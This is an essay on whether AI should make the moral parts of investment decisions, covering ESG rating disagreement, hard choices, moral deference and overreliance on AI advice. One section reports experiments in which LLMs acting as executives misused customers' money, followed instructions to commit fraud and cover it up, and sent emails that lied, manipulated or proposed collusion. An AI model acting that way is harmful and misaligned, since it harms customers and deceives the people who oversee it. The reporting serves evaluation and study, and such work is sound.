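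### Sin stocks and rising returns

An officer's moral judgement may also depend on how much money is at stake. Niszczota, Conway and Białek, in *Unethical Investments*, tested this with *sin stocks*, shares in companies that many people regard as socially harmful, such as tobacco producers and casinos. In their main experiment, 644 Americans recruited online imagined dividing a sum of money between 14 industries and the rest of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. One group was given 14 controversial industries and the other 14 ordinary ones. Each person answered six times, as the extra return expected from the 14 industries over the rest of the index rose from 0 to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 percentage points.

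With no extra return, 39 percent of the sin-stock group put nothing into those stocks, while 10 percent of the other group put nothing into the ordinary industries. As the return rose, most people put more into the sin stocks, though the average increase was smaller than for the ordinary industries. Moral concern mostly affected whether people responded to the return at all. Twenty-one percent of the sin-stock group didn't change their investment, compared with 4 percent of the other group. Among people who did change it, the two groups didn't differ significantly in how strongly they responded.

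Someone who refuses tobacco shares at an equal return but accepts them for 16 extra points isn't necessarily inconsistent, though Niszczota and colleagues call the change "moral decay". That person may think the harm matters but can be outweighed, and may even plan to give the profit away. The choices were also hypothetical, and the researchers excluded 116 people whose allocations fell as returns increased, so the results can't show how erratic people are. They do show that judgements differ between people. Those who tended to reject harming someone for a good end in a set of moral dilemmas were more reluctant to buy sin stocks and responded less to higher returns.

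A fund that has promised its members never to hold tobacco makes a mistake if it lets the return on tobacco shares influence its decision at all. A program with a list of excluded companies won't make this mistake, but neither will an officer with the same list on paper. The rule protects the fund from temptation with or without a computer. A program instructed to maximise returns would buy the tobacco shares to gain a fraction of a percentage point.

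### Why ESG ratings disagree

Many funds buy their judgements from professional raters, who also disagree. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 companies, using data from 2014. Correlations between the agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rose and fell together perfectly. Credit ratings, which estimate whether a borrower will default, correlate at 0.99.

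Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water and labour practices, plus a remainder that only one agency used. They estimated how much each category counted towards each agency's rating, and then split the disagreement into three parts:

| Source of disagreement | What differs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which matters the agencies include, for example whether lobbying counts | 38% |
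| Measurement | How they measure the same matter | 56% |
| Weight | How much each matter counts towards the total | 6% |

Leaving lobbying out of a rating is a judgement about its importance, so scope involves values as well as weight does. The small share for weight is therefore not enough to conclude that the agencies mostly share the same values and just need better data. The shares also depend on the method. When Berg and colleagues repeated the analysis with a regression-based method, scope mattered as much as measurement, although weight remained minor.

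Machines could help with some of the measurement. The agencies disagreed even about some plain facts in public records, such as whether the same person was both chief executive and chair of the board. A program can check that for thousands of companies. Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which an agency that thought well of a company in one category tended to score it well in others. This explained about 15 percent of the variation in category scores. A fund could reduce the effect by having a program score labour practices without showing it anything else about the company.

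Other disagreements about measurement would remain even with perfect data. One agency may judge labour practices by how many workers leave and another by how many sue, and both counts can be correct. A company whose workers are too frightened to do either will look good on both measures, so if every agency used both, they would agree about that company and be wrong. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising the ratings on the related ground that it would fix an imperfect measure in place and let companies manipulate it.

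ESG rating agencies agree only moderately with each other, which matters for judging claims that AI can now do their work. *AI-Powered Sustainable Finance* (Garrido-Merchán, Vaquero Lafuente and Aracil, 2026) reviews 398 papers and includes models that estimate ESG scores from financial ratios for companies that no agency has rated. Such a model counts as accurate if it reproduces an agency's score. But a model that matched one agency perfectly would match another poorly, and its accuracy would not show how any company treats its workers.

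Some of the work in the review has a firmer test. Citterio and King (2023) used ESG data to forecast financial distress at banks, an outcome that can be checked, and their model did better than traditional financial ratios and logistic regression, a standard statistical method. But both methods are mechanical in Meehl's sense, so the comparison can help a fund choose between two programs but not between a program and an analyst. Song and colleagues (2025) report that predictive models improved the detection of greenwashing, or misleading environmental claims, in Chinese heavy industry by more than 20 percent over benchmark approaches. The reliability of that figure depends on how accurately claims were classified as misleading beforehand.

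### An outcome to score against

The case for trusting the machine over the person depends on having an outcome against which to score both. Meehl limited his claim to questions with a small set of possible answers and thought open-ended questions still needed an expert. In a later piece also called *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) argues that ESG ratings, unlike credit ratings, will keep diverging because they lack a single measurable outcome.

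Inspections can test a program's factual findings about suppliers, but inspectors visit few suppliers, and mostly those that somebody already suspects. If the program wrongly clears a company that nobody inspects, the error will not appear in its record. To measure the program's accuracy fairly, the fund would have to pay for inspections at a random sample of the companies the program cleared.

The fund can check whether a program has applied a standard correctly when the standard is as precise as Norway's coal criterion, but not when it depends on a word like "contributed". In that case the fund could test the program against the past decisions of a respected ethics council, but this would measure agreement with the council, just as testing a model of ESG scores measures agreement with a rating agency.

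A fund can use later outcomes to check some of the predictions behind a value judgement, but not the judgement itself. A trustee may want to keep a company's shares because they think it is more likely to reform under pressure from its owners. The fund can compare that forecast with what the company does next, but not with what it would have done after a sale. Norway's fund can calculate what its ethical exclusions have cost in returns, but no later event will settle whether avoiding weapons manufacturers was worth that cost.

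If a fund's program has found more cases of forced labour than its analysts have, the fund has good reason to let the program do the searching. But that result doesn't show that the program should also decide how much forced labour is too much. Deciding in one's own name isn't a prediction, so neither the officer nor the program can be more accurate at it.

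## Can a machine make the moral part of the decision?

Neither weighing a fund's values nor deciding on its behalf has an outcome that can be scored, so who should do each is a matter for argument. Some arguments against delegating these steps to a machine would fail if the machine became good enough, while others would apply even to a perfect one.

### Weizenbaum's two claims

In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's sentences into questions. Weizenbaum knew that the program understood nothing, and it disturbed him that people confided in it anyway and that some psychiatrists hoped to automate therapy. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that judgement is not calculation and that a machine without a human life lacks much of what people draw on when they judge. He also argued that we ought not to give computers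 certain tasks even if they could do them.

The claim about ability looks weaker than it did in 1976. If a fund asks a current LLM about a mine that would displace a village, the LLM can bring up the graves the villagers would leave behind, the difference between compensating people and getting their consent, and the people elsewhere who may lose their homes to climate change if the metal isn't mined. Most trustees, like the model, have never lost a home. They know about it from other people's accounts, and developers have trained LLMs on many of these. But a trustee has lost something at some time, and can feel ashamed of taking someone else's loss lightly. This difference counts against using the model only if it makes the trustee's decisions better, or if the villagers are owed a judge who can feel loss and shame.

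Weizenbaum argued that computers shouldn't make some decisions, even if they are able to. The computer scientist John McCarthy had asked what judges know that we can't tell a computer. Weizenbaum thought the question itself was obscene, because it would be wrong to make a computer a judge even if we could tell it everything judges know. He objected especially to replacing people in roles that involve respect, understanding and love between people. Therapy is clearly such a role. Investors seldom meet the people their money affects, so most of their decisions fall somewhere between therapy and a task like checking a mining company's coal income against a threshold, which clearly doesn't involve that kind of relationship.

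The best reply is that respect is worth little to villagers who lose their homes because a tired trustee made a mistake. If a machine reliably made decisions that left such villagers better off, keeping a human in charge would seem to serve the trustee's dignity more than the villagers'. A defender of Weizenbaum therefore needs to say what we would lose by delegating the decision, and why a good outcome wouldn't make up for it. Later writers offer several answers.

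### The mine and the village

Suppose that a fund can finance one of two nickel mines. The northern mine would produce a lot of metal for electric-car batteries and so avoid a lot of emissions, but the company would have to move a village. The southern mine would produce less and displace nobody. A program scores both from 0 to 100 and combines the two scores into one:

| | Emissions avoided | Treatment of local people | Total if emissions count for 50% | Total if emissions count for 60% |
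|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern mine | 90 | 20 | 55 | 62 |
| Southern mine | 50 | 70 | 60 | 58 |

The ranking reverses when the weight on emissions passes about 56 percent, although no fact about either mine has changed. Whoever set the weight in effect chose the mine, perhaps years earlier and with different companies in mind. A trustee who reads only "northern 62, southern 58" can't see this, and may think the program has determined which mine is better.

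Moving the weight to the right place won't necessarily help, because there may be no right place. In *Human in the Loop!*, the philosopher Ruth Chang defines a hard choice as one between options that we can compare even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Typically, each is better in some respects and their overall value is similar. In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, she says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another. She thinks this is true of lengths and weights but not of values.

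A standard way to test whether two options are equally good is to improve one slightly. If the two mines were exactly equal, one percent more nickel from the northern mine would make it the better choice. But trustees who couldn't decide before would almost certainly still be unable to decide. The program can't reproduce this indecision. If emissions count for five ninths of the total, both mines score 58.9, and any improvement to one, however small, breaks the tie.

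The mines might instead be incomparable, but Chang argued against this in earlier work. A northern mine that displaced the village and produced almost no nickel would clearly be worse than the southern one. Adding one tonne of output at a time would eventually turn it into the real northern mine. If one tonne can't make two comparable options incomparable, the real mines must be comparable too. But similar reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that taking away single grains never destroys a heap of sand. Some philosophers, including John Broome, therefore think that it is merely vague which option is better.

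Chang also distinguishes parity by when we may toss a coin. When we are uncertain, or the options are incomparable or vaguely ranked, she thinks nothing about how the options relate forbids a coin toss. In a hard choice, where the options are on a par, she thinks a coin toss is never permissible on that basis. Tossing a coin over the village does seem outrageous, but that may be because the villagers are owed a reason, even if the trustees are merely unsure which mine is better. The coin toss therefore supports parity less than Chang suggests. The fund doesn't need to settle this, because a program with a weight of 60 percent gives a definite answer where the reasons give none, whether the mines are on a par or vaguely ranked.

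On Chang's view, people in this position can *commit* to one option, and putting themselves behind it gives them a reason they didn't have before. If the trustees choose the southern mine, they make their fund one that doesn't profit from evictions, and this bears on their decisions next year.

### Could a machine learn the commitment?

One reply is that a machine could learn what the trustees are committed to. Chang mentions systems that start out uncertain about their goal and infer it from what people do. Suppose the trustees have turned down nine projects that would have displaced somebody. The model predicts that they will turn down the tenth, and if the tenth is much like the others, it would be pointless to make them agonise again.

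The prediction is less useful if the nine projects were shopping centres and golf courses. In that case the trustees have never had to compare displacement with a large climate benefit, so there is no commitment on record for the model to learn. People also change their minds. The Norwegian review committee weighed the old considerations about nuclear weapons again in 2026 and reached a different conclusion, which a model trained on the fund's past exclusions would presumably not have predicted. And if the trustees adopt whatever the model predicts, its predictions will always come true, so their accuracy will no longer be evidence that the model has learned the trustees' values.

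People can stand behind a rule only as far as they have some idea of what it will make them do. Trustees who adopt Norway's coal criterion know roughly which companies it will exclude. Trustees could also commit to doing whatever the model infers from their fund's record, and this would be a real commitment, but they wouldn't know whether it included evicting the village. So a machine can carry out a commitment, and can remind the trustees of one they have forgotten, but someone has to make the commitment first.

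*AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) argues that agents built to optimise several objectives at once are structurally unable to identify incommensurable options or resolve the choice between them. It adds that putting a human in the loop won't be enough in many settings. The argument seems right about the scoring program. But an LLM can return more than a number, and if the fund asks it about the two mines, it may well answer that neither is better. Chang's statement that current technology makes no room for hard choices is therefore too strong if it is about what a system can write.

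The fund can test whether an LLM can *recognise* hard choices. It could describe the two mines to the model ten times, changing their order and sometimes adding one percent to the output of one of them. A useful model would label the choice hard every time, but wouldn't label a choice between the southern mine and one that was worse in every way as hard. This is close to what Chang wants. She proposes designing machines that choose for us so that they recognise hard choices and bring people in at that point. She doesn't propose banning such machines, which she thinks will proliferate anyway. The Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes her project to develop such a design with British government funding.

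Funds often reserve the largest decisions for people and automate the small ones. Tech Policy Press' *Should we leave it to AI to make our hard choices* argues that the dividing line should instead be the structure of the choice and the values at stake. A program could decide whether to move a billion dollars between two index funds that differ only in their fees. The community lender's choice between a clinic and a bakery involves little money but may be a hard choice in Chang's sense.

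### When the score replaces the value

A fund with badly chosen weights may make the wrong decision about the mine. Worse, it may forget what the weights were for, a risk the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes in *Value Capture* (2024). In his account, people and institutions with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count.

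An ESG score could displace the moral aim it was meant to serve in a pension fund. The members don't want to profit from other people's misery, so the trustees buy ratings. A few years later, the trustees are discussing how to raise the portfolio's average score from 61 to 65. They could do this by selling a low-scoring company that treats its workers better every year and buying one that scores well because it is good at reporting, and everyone involved would believe the fund had become more ethical.

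*The ethics of ESG*, by the anthropologist Matthew Archer (2022), draws on his interviews in 2018 and 2019 with the sustainability team and several portfolio managers at a large European bank. Johan, who handled the team's communications, told Archer that they couldn't go out and talk to every company: "We rely on data." About a dozen analysts cleaned up data that often conflicted and made it resemble the financial indicators that portfolio managers already trusted.

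Two of those portfolio managers, Jim and Ronald, discussed an American executive who had wanted $100 million in pay. Ronald said this much inequality was probably not sustainable for a company rooted in their part of the world. He immediately corrected himself ("But that's a personal view") and went back to whether such pay creates the right incentives. They also discussed a Latin American mining company whose leaking dam had polluted hundreds of square miles and killed people. The bank hadn't invested in the mining company, but had invested in companies that bought from it. Ronald treated the dam as an environmental risk that creates a financial one, which an investor should include in the calculation.

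Archer concludes that these investors treat the market as the moral agent. They expect the market, given the right data, to produce the efficient outcome, which they also take to be the ethical one. A flat rule, such as never investing in oil, therefore looks unethical to them because it is inefficient. When something terrible happens, they can blame poor data or inadequate reporting standards rather than anyone's decision.

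This isn't quite value capture, because Ronald still had his own view of inequality and could put it into words, but didn't think he should use it at work. The ESG score hadn't replaced his judgement either, since he and Jim struggled to name a case in which ESG indicators had been useful to them. If any number had captured their reasoning, it was the share price. Ronald had some reason to keep his view out of his work, since he managed other people's savings and his clients hadn't asked for his opinions about pay. But then somebody else at the bank needed to bring in the *clients'* opinions, and the people best placed to do so were translating them into financial risk. Archer talked to a small number of people at one bank, so other banks may do better. His interviews do show that investors could hand over the moral part of a decision well before LLMs were good enough to help.

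The best defence of scores is that, like a written list of exclusions, they protect an officer from temptation. The members can also check a score, but not how seriously the officer takes misery. Nguyen accepts that simple measures help large groups coordinate, but objects to letting them set our goals. A fund could meet this objection by writing down in ordinary language what the score is for, and regularly reading about a few companies in full to see whether the score still tracks that purpose.

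LLMs could make this easier because they let a fund work with text where it once needed numbers. Instead of reducing the dam to "environment: 31", a program can now write a paragraph about who died and what the company did afterwards. But nobody can sort 7,000 paragraphs, so a busy manager will eventually ask the model to score them from 0 to 100.

### Magnifica Humanitas

Unlike Ronald, faith-based investors deliberately bring their moral views to work. The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about AI. The Pope signed it on 15 May 2026, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, on labour and capital in the industrial age. Leo XIV writes in paragraph 9 that technology is neither in itself the solution to humanity's problems nor inherently evil, which rules out both techno-chauvinism and its opposite. He adds that no technology is neutral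 in practice, because its character comes from the people who invent, fund, regulate and use it.

Investors are on that list. Zellner and Devitt (2026), in *Safeguarding the human person*, read the passage as saying that investors help to shape what AI becomes. Both write for FaithInvest, a charity that helps religious groups to invest according to their beliefs. They report that the encyclical also warns against "Babel syndrome", by which the Pope means forced uniformity, reductionism and the worship of profit at the expense of the weak. Nguyen's worry about scores is similar to this warning, but secular. The encyclical also holds that AI imitates the functions of a mind but doesn't experience, suffer, love or take responsibility.

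The point about responsibility does not depend on theology. An LLM can write "I take full responsibility", but it has no job to lose and no members to face. This argument concerns the fourth step, deciding in one's own name, and would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. The point about imitation is harder to use against delegating the third step. If a model's imitation of weighing consistently led to the same decisions as real weighing, an investor who didn't share the Pope's view of the person would want to know what was missing.

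Zellner and Devitt recommend that investors' written policies exclude some companies, such as those that use AI to persecute religious groups. Other companies, such as those that use AI in hiring without serious oversight, would get "heightened scrutiny" and a limited time to improve. The investor would decide beforehand what triggers each response. These proposals concern the companies in a portfolio, not the investor's own software, but they also suggest a way to divide the work between people and software. People weigh the values once and write criteria they are willing to defend, and a program can then look for companies that meet them. Some criteria, such as the one against business models that dehumanise people, would still need human judgement in each case.

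In *The challenge of AI, the dignity and integrity of the human person* (2026), Zellner and Devitt say that faith investors ask "is this good?" as well as "is this profitable?". They also disclose that AI helped draft the article, and they mention a trustee of a Catholic organisation who uses AI to get through an otherwise overwhelming workload. They think that careful use of AI frees people's attention for the work that needs their judgement. That may well be true of this trustee, but the workload could also tempt her to let AI do the judging.

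### Doing right on someone else's advice

A Catholic who sells a company's shares because of an encyclical is deferring to someone else's moral judgement. If all moral deference is objectionable, then so is this. Yet many philosophers find deference about right and wrong stranger than deference about facts. Few people would object to a trustee relying on a geologist's estimate of how much nickel is in the ground, but it seems worse for a trustee to oppose the eviction of a village only because a chatbot said it would be wrong.

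Alison Hills (2009) argues in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* that we should want moral understanding as well as true moral beliefs. Understanding why something is wrong means being able to explain it in one's own words and apply the reason to similar cases. Suppose the trustee follows the chatbot's advice and votes for the southern mine. The next year, a reservoir threatens a fishing camp where people live for only three months a year. The trustee doesn't know whether the same objection applies, because they never knew what it was.

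David Enoch (2014) gives the best reply in *A Defense of Moral Deference*. When we act on our own moral judgement, other people bear much of the risk that we are wrong. Deferring to somebody who is more likely to be right lowers that risk, and it would be self-indulgent to put others in more danger for the sake of our own understanding. The villagers would surely prefer a trustee who spares them but can't explain why to one who evicts them and fully understands his reasons.

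For a single decision, I think most people would side with the villagers, and so with Enoch. But a trustee makes many decisions, and one who understands the first will need less help with the second. (Whether people who keep deferring lose the ability to judge for themselves is a question for experiments.) A trustee can also take advice without deferring. If the chatbot explains that the villagers never consented, and the trustee sees why this matters, the trustee has the understanding Hills wants. However, if a thousand funds take moral advice from the same model, they will all make its mistakes at once, which is a risk most human advisers don't pose.

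Enoch's argument also works only if the adviser is the better judge and the trustee has some way of knowing it. People do rate LLMs' moral judgements highly. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 299 American adults moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without saying which was which. The participants rated GPT-4's higher on almost every measure, including trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared advice from a later model, GPT-4o, with advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Americans rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

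These ratings undermine any claim that people can tell that a machine's moral advice is hollow. But they measure how good the advice *seems* to readers who don't have to act on it, and an articulate adviser with bad judgement could also get high ratings. A trustee deciding whether to defer to a model needs to consider what models do as well as how they write.

### How models behave when money is at stake

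The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, after its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had used customers' money to cover his hedge fund's debts. In *Chat Bankman-Fried?*, Biancotti, Camassa and colleagues (2025) at the Bank of Italy told twelve LLMs to act as the chief executive of a financial institution and tested whether the models would misuse customers' assets to repay the company's debts. The researchers then varied the incentives and constraints and estimated how much each change affected the models' behaviour.

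The models differed greatly in how willing they were to misuse the money in the basic scenario. Expected profit, attitude to risk and regulation generally shifted their choices in the directions economic theory predicts. This is reassuring about the models' grasp of economics, but not about their ethics, because whether it is acceptable to take customers' money shouldn't depend on the expected profit. Central Banking's *‘Chat Bankman-Fried’ has poor grasp of governance* reports the stranger result that the models understood what embezzlement means but took more risks when governance structures were in place. Perhaps they treated the structures as a safety net, as some human executives do, though the result alone can't show that.

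The experiment tests whether a model meets a minimum standard, not how it weighs values that really conflict, since taking customers' money isn't a hard choice in Chang's sense. A model that fails shouldn't be choosing between the mines, but passing shows only that a model won't steal in this scenario. Announcing *Chat Bankman-Fried* on the forum LessWrong, one of the team wrote that it grew out of failed attempts to replicate an experiment in which an LLM agent engaged in insider trading. Behaviour in these simulations can evidently be hard to reproduce.

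Not all newer models have improved. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) describes a related experiment, not a replication, in which researchers instructed 16 LLMs to protect a company's profits and then gave them criminal instructions involving fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the runs, and seven of those did so systematically. The other four, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, resisted. The researchers developed the scenario on another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and knew that it could elicit a cover-up there, so the results don't show how often models would do this in ordinary work. But many funds would give a model a similar instruction to protect profits.

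Choosing a reputable developer may not protect a fund from this problem. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) reports that in simulated markets, between 3.5 and 38.1 percent of a model's emails were misaligned, which included lying, manipulation and proposals to collude. The rate varied more between versions within one developer's family (a standard deviation of 10 percentage points) than between the families' averages (about 2). The exact ratio means little, because averages vary less than the individual figures behind them and some models sent as few as 21 emails. Still, a fund that has tested one version of a model can't assume that the result holds for a newer one.

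Training a model to behave better can also change judgements that don't look moral. *AI as Decision-Maker* (2024) reports an experiment in which models from the French company Mistral each made an investment decision 100 times. The version trained to be harmless, helpful and honest invested significantly less than the original, and the reduction was larger than in versions trained for only one of these qualities. Those models are now old, and current ones may not respond in the same way. If they do, a pension fund that picks a model for its good character may also get one that invests more cautiously, and its trustees will then have changed how much risk they take with members' pensions without discussing it.

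## Do investors rely too much on machine advice?

A fund with an excellent program can still decide badly if its staff follow the program when it is wrong and ignore it when it is right. Experimenters have observed people doing both. But most experiments measure how much people follow advice, which doesn't show how often they were wrong to follow it.

### Measuring reliance

For numerical estimates, researchers often use the *weight of advice*. It compares how far a person moved towards the advice with how far they could have moved:

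weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose an analyst estimates that a clothing company has 100 subcontractors. A program's estimate is 140, and the analyst settles on 130. The weight of advice is 30/40, or 0.75. It would be 0 if the analyst had ignored the program and 1 if the analyst had adopted its figure.

Whether 0.75 is too much depends on how accurate the analyst and the program are. If their errors are independent, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest expected squared error is

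best weight = A² / (A² + P²)

where A is the analyst's typical error and P is the program's. If they are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5, and the analyst in the example moved too far. If the analyst's typical error is twice the program's, the best weight is 4/5, and the analyst should have moved slightly further. A high weight of advice is therefore not evidence of overreliance unless we also know who is more accurate.

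The measure also fails when the advice matches the person's first estimate, because the formula then divides by zero. Researchers usually drop these cases, although the advice may have made the person much more confident. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) mention this problem in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* and add that the measure suits only continuous scales. It therefore can't describe a decision to hold or sell.

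For decisions like that, we can measure reliance by counting cases. Suppose an officer and a program disagree about whether each of 100 companies used forced labour, and investigators later establish which ones did. The officer's initial answer was right for 40 companies, but the officer switched to the program's answer for 24 of them, so the overreliance rate is 24/40, or 60 percent. The program was right about the other 60 companies, but the officer refused to switch for 15 of them, so the underreliance rate is 15/60, or 25 percent.

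Even with an overreliance rate of 60 percent, this officer ends up with 61 right answers (16 + 45), compared with 40 for the officer alone and 60 for the program alone. Now suppose a manager warns the officer to be more sceptical. The officer then switches wrongly in only 12 cases but refuses wrongly in 30. Overreliance falls to 30 percent, underreliance rises to 50 percent, and the officer gets only 58 answers right. A fund that tries to reduce overreliance therefore needs to watch both rates.

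To calculate them, a researcher needs to know what the person thought before seeing the advice and what the right answer was. Few of the investment experiments provide both.

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Research on automation bias began with aircraft. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how people use automated aids in the cockpit. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was very reliable but not perfect, and the participants who had it did worse at monitoring than those without it. They made errors of *omission*, missing events that the computer didn't report, and errors of *commission*, following a recommendation that fully reliable instruments contradicted.

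The pension fund would make an error of omission if it missed forced labour because the program raised no flag, and an error of commission if it sold a company because of a flag that the company's own file disproves.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people who had watched a forecasting model make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human. But *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

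These results can all be true, because people may start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust after seeing it fail. If so, their trust depends largely on whether they see its failures. A fund will not see the failure if its program wrongly clears a supplier that nobody inspects.

### What executives do with AI advice

Keding and Meissner (2021), in *Managerial overreliance on AI-augmented decision-making processes*, gave 150 senior executives a short written scenario about an investment in research and development. The executives were more favourable to the investment when the advice came from an AI-based system, and judged the decision to be of higher quality. Keding and Meissner attribute this to greater trust in the adviser and the impression that the process was more structured.

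The study's design doesn't justify the word "overreliance" in the paper's title. The investment was invented and had no outcome, so nobody can say whether the executives should have trusted the AI less. If AI advice on such projects is better, they were right to give it more weight. The result about perceived quality is more worrying, because executives who believe a process was rigorous have less reason to check its output.

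According to MIT Sloan Management Review (2021), the same two researchers gave 140 senior executives in the United States an identical choice about investing in a new technology and told all of them that an AI-based system had recommended it. They then asked the executives how likely they were to invest and how much. Some executives committed up to 18 percent more than others on the same advice, depending on their decision-making style.

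The researchers sorted the executives into three types. "Skeptics" preferred to keep control and didn't follow the recommendation, "interactors" weighed it against their own view, and "delegators" largely handed the decision over. The researchers suggest that delegators may treat the AI as insurance in case something goes wrong. This motive is plausible, but the choice that MIT Sloan Management Review describes can't confirm it, because nothing went wrong and nobody had to take the blame.

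The differences matter for the argument that machines reduce noise. Even if a program gives every officer the same report on a clothing company, the decision can still depend on whether a sceptic or a delegator happens to handle the file. The experiment doesn't show which type of executive was right, for the same reason as before.

*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes another experiment, from Harvard Business Review. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent price chart for the chipmaker Nvidia and privately forecast its share price one month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Afterwards everyone made a second forecast, and the researchers could check the forecasts against the real price.

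The ChatGPT users raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to each other lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, it turned out that consulting ChatGPT had made forecasts less accurate and discussion had made them more accurate. The ChatGPT users also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence. (It might also be a sign of copying, if ChatGPT gave its own figures to the cent.)

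The accuracy result is much weaker than the number of executives makes it look, because they all forecast the same share on the same date, so there was only one outcome. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and did worse, so the price presumably came in below the typical forecast. If Nvidia had risen sharply that month, the same optimism would have made them more accurate than their colleagues. A fair test would need forecasts for many shares over many months.

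The evidence that the forecasts changed is stronger, because it doesn't depend on what the price did afterwards. The reported explanations are that ChatGPT extrapolated from the past rise, that its detailed answers impressed people, that it lacked the caution people feel after a steep rise, that peers moderate each other's extreme views, and that access to a clever tool made people feel they knew more. The experiment only compared talking to ChatGPT with talking to colleagues, so it couldn't separate these explanations. The version of ChatGPT used also had no live market data. A current model that can look up the news might be less optimistic, though it might be more persuasive when it is optimistic.

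### Customers at a savings bank

Yang and colleagues came closer to real investing. In 2021 they recruited 137 customers who were visiting two branches of a large German savings bank, and analysed the choices of 130. Each customer considered ten real personal loans from a lending platform and decided, for each loan, whether to invest 100 euros provided by the researchers or keep the money. The researchers chose at least a tenth of the customers by lottery and paid them according to one of their decisions. The loans had already ended, so the researchers knew which borrowers had defaulted.

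Customers decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. One group got advice from a neural network that the researchers had trained on about a million old loans. A second group got advice that a banker had produced with the network's help, and knew that the network was involved. A third group got the same advice but was told only about the banker.

For four of the loans, the network alone and the banker with the network gave identical advice. On these loans, customers' final decisions matched the network's advice 68.3 percent of the time and the joint advice 79.2 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues estimated that involving a banker raised the rate of matching decisions by 15.5 percentage points across all ten loans, after adjusting for differences between customers.

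Yang and colleagues then tried to find out why. Customers who heard only about the banker were not less likely to follow the advice to a statistically significant degree. They should have been if customers thought that a banker and a network together gave better advice than either alone. A further online experiment also found no evidence that people thought the joint advice was better, but it did find signs that they felt more emotional trust when a human adviser was involved. The effect was also stronger for riskier loans.

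Both kinds of advice were right about seven of the ten loans, so customers who followed the advice more tended to earn more. But customers who trusted a banker's presence for reasons unrelated to accuracy would have followed bad advice just as readily. Similarly, the pension fund's trustees may accept a clean report on a clothing company more easily if an officer has signed it, whether or not the officer checked anything.

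Many customers would have made the same decision without advice, so the 68.3 percent isn't an overreliance rate. The figure also comes from lending decisions with a purely financial goal, and nobody told the customers that a borrower would spend the money on something cruel.

### An assistant that was wrong on purpose

Researchers can measure overreliance more directly if they control when the machine is wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this with seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is usually wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

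In the first experiment, 121 people solved the puzzles alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation. People consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7 percent of its right answers and 79.8 percent of its wrong ones.

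| | Share of puzzles answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that a person adopts an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They distinguish it from automation bias, which concerns particular errors of omission and commission, and from *cognitive offloading*, in which a person hands over a defined task, such as a sum, but keeps thinking about the problem.

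The figure of 79.8 percent overstates how much damage the wrong answers did. Most answers were wrong even without a chatbot, so many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway. People consulted the chatbot and followed its wrong answer on about 42 percent of the puzzles where it was wrong, but accuracy on those puzzles fell by only 14 percentage points. This suggests that in roughly one in three of these cases, people gave up a right answer they would otherwise have reached. That is still a large share, given that they could have checked the answers with simple arithmetic.

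Access to the chatbot helped on average. If it was right half the time, people with access answered about 51 percent of the puzzles correctly, compared with 46 percent for people without it. By the same calculation, access would help as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36 percent of the time, assuming people stayed equally willing to follow it. Models in 2026 would do far better than that on these puzzles, so the researchers had to instruct theirs to give wrong answers. Following a good model is sensible for most people most of the time, and Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be the best choice.

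People didn't notice which of the chatbot's answers to trust. Those who had the chatbot were more confident in their answers than those who didn't (77.0 out of 100 against 65.3), even though it was wrong about half the time. In a later experiment, where people rated their confidence on every puzzle, they were about as confident when the chatbot had been wrong as when it had been right. An officer's confidence in a cleared company may therefore give the trustees little evidence of whether the program got it right.

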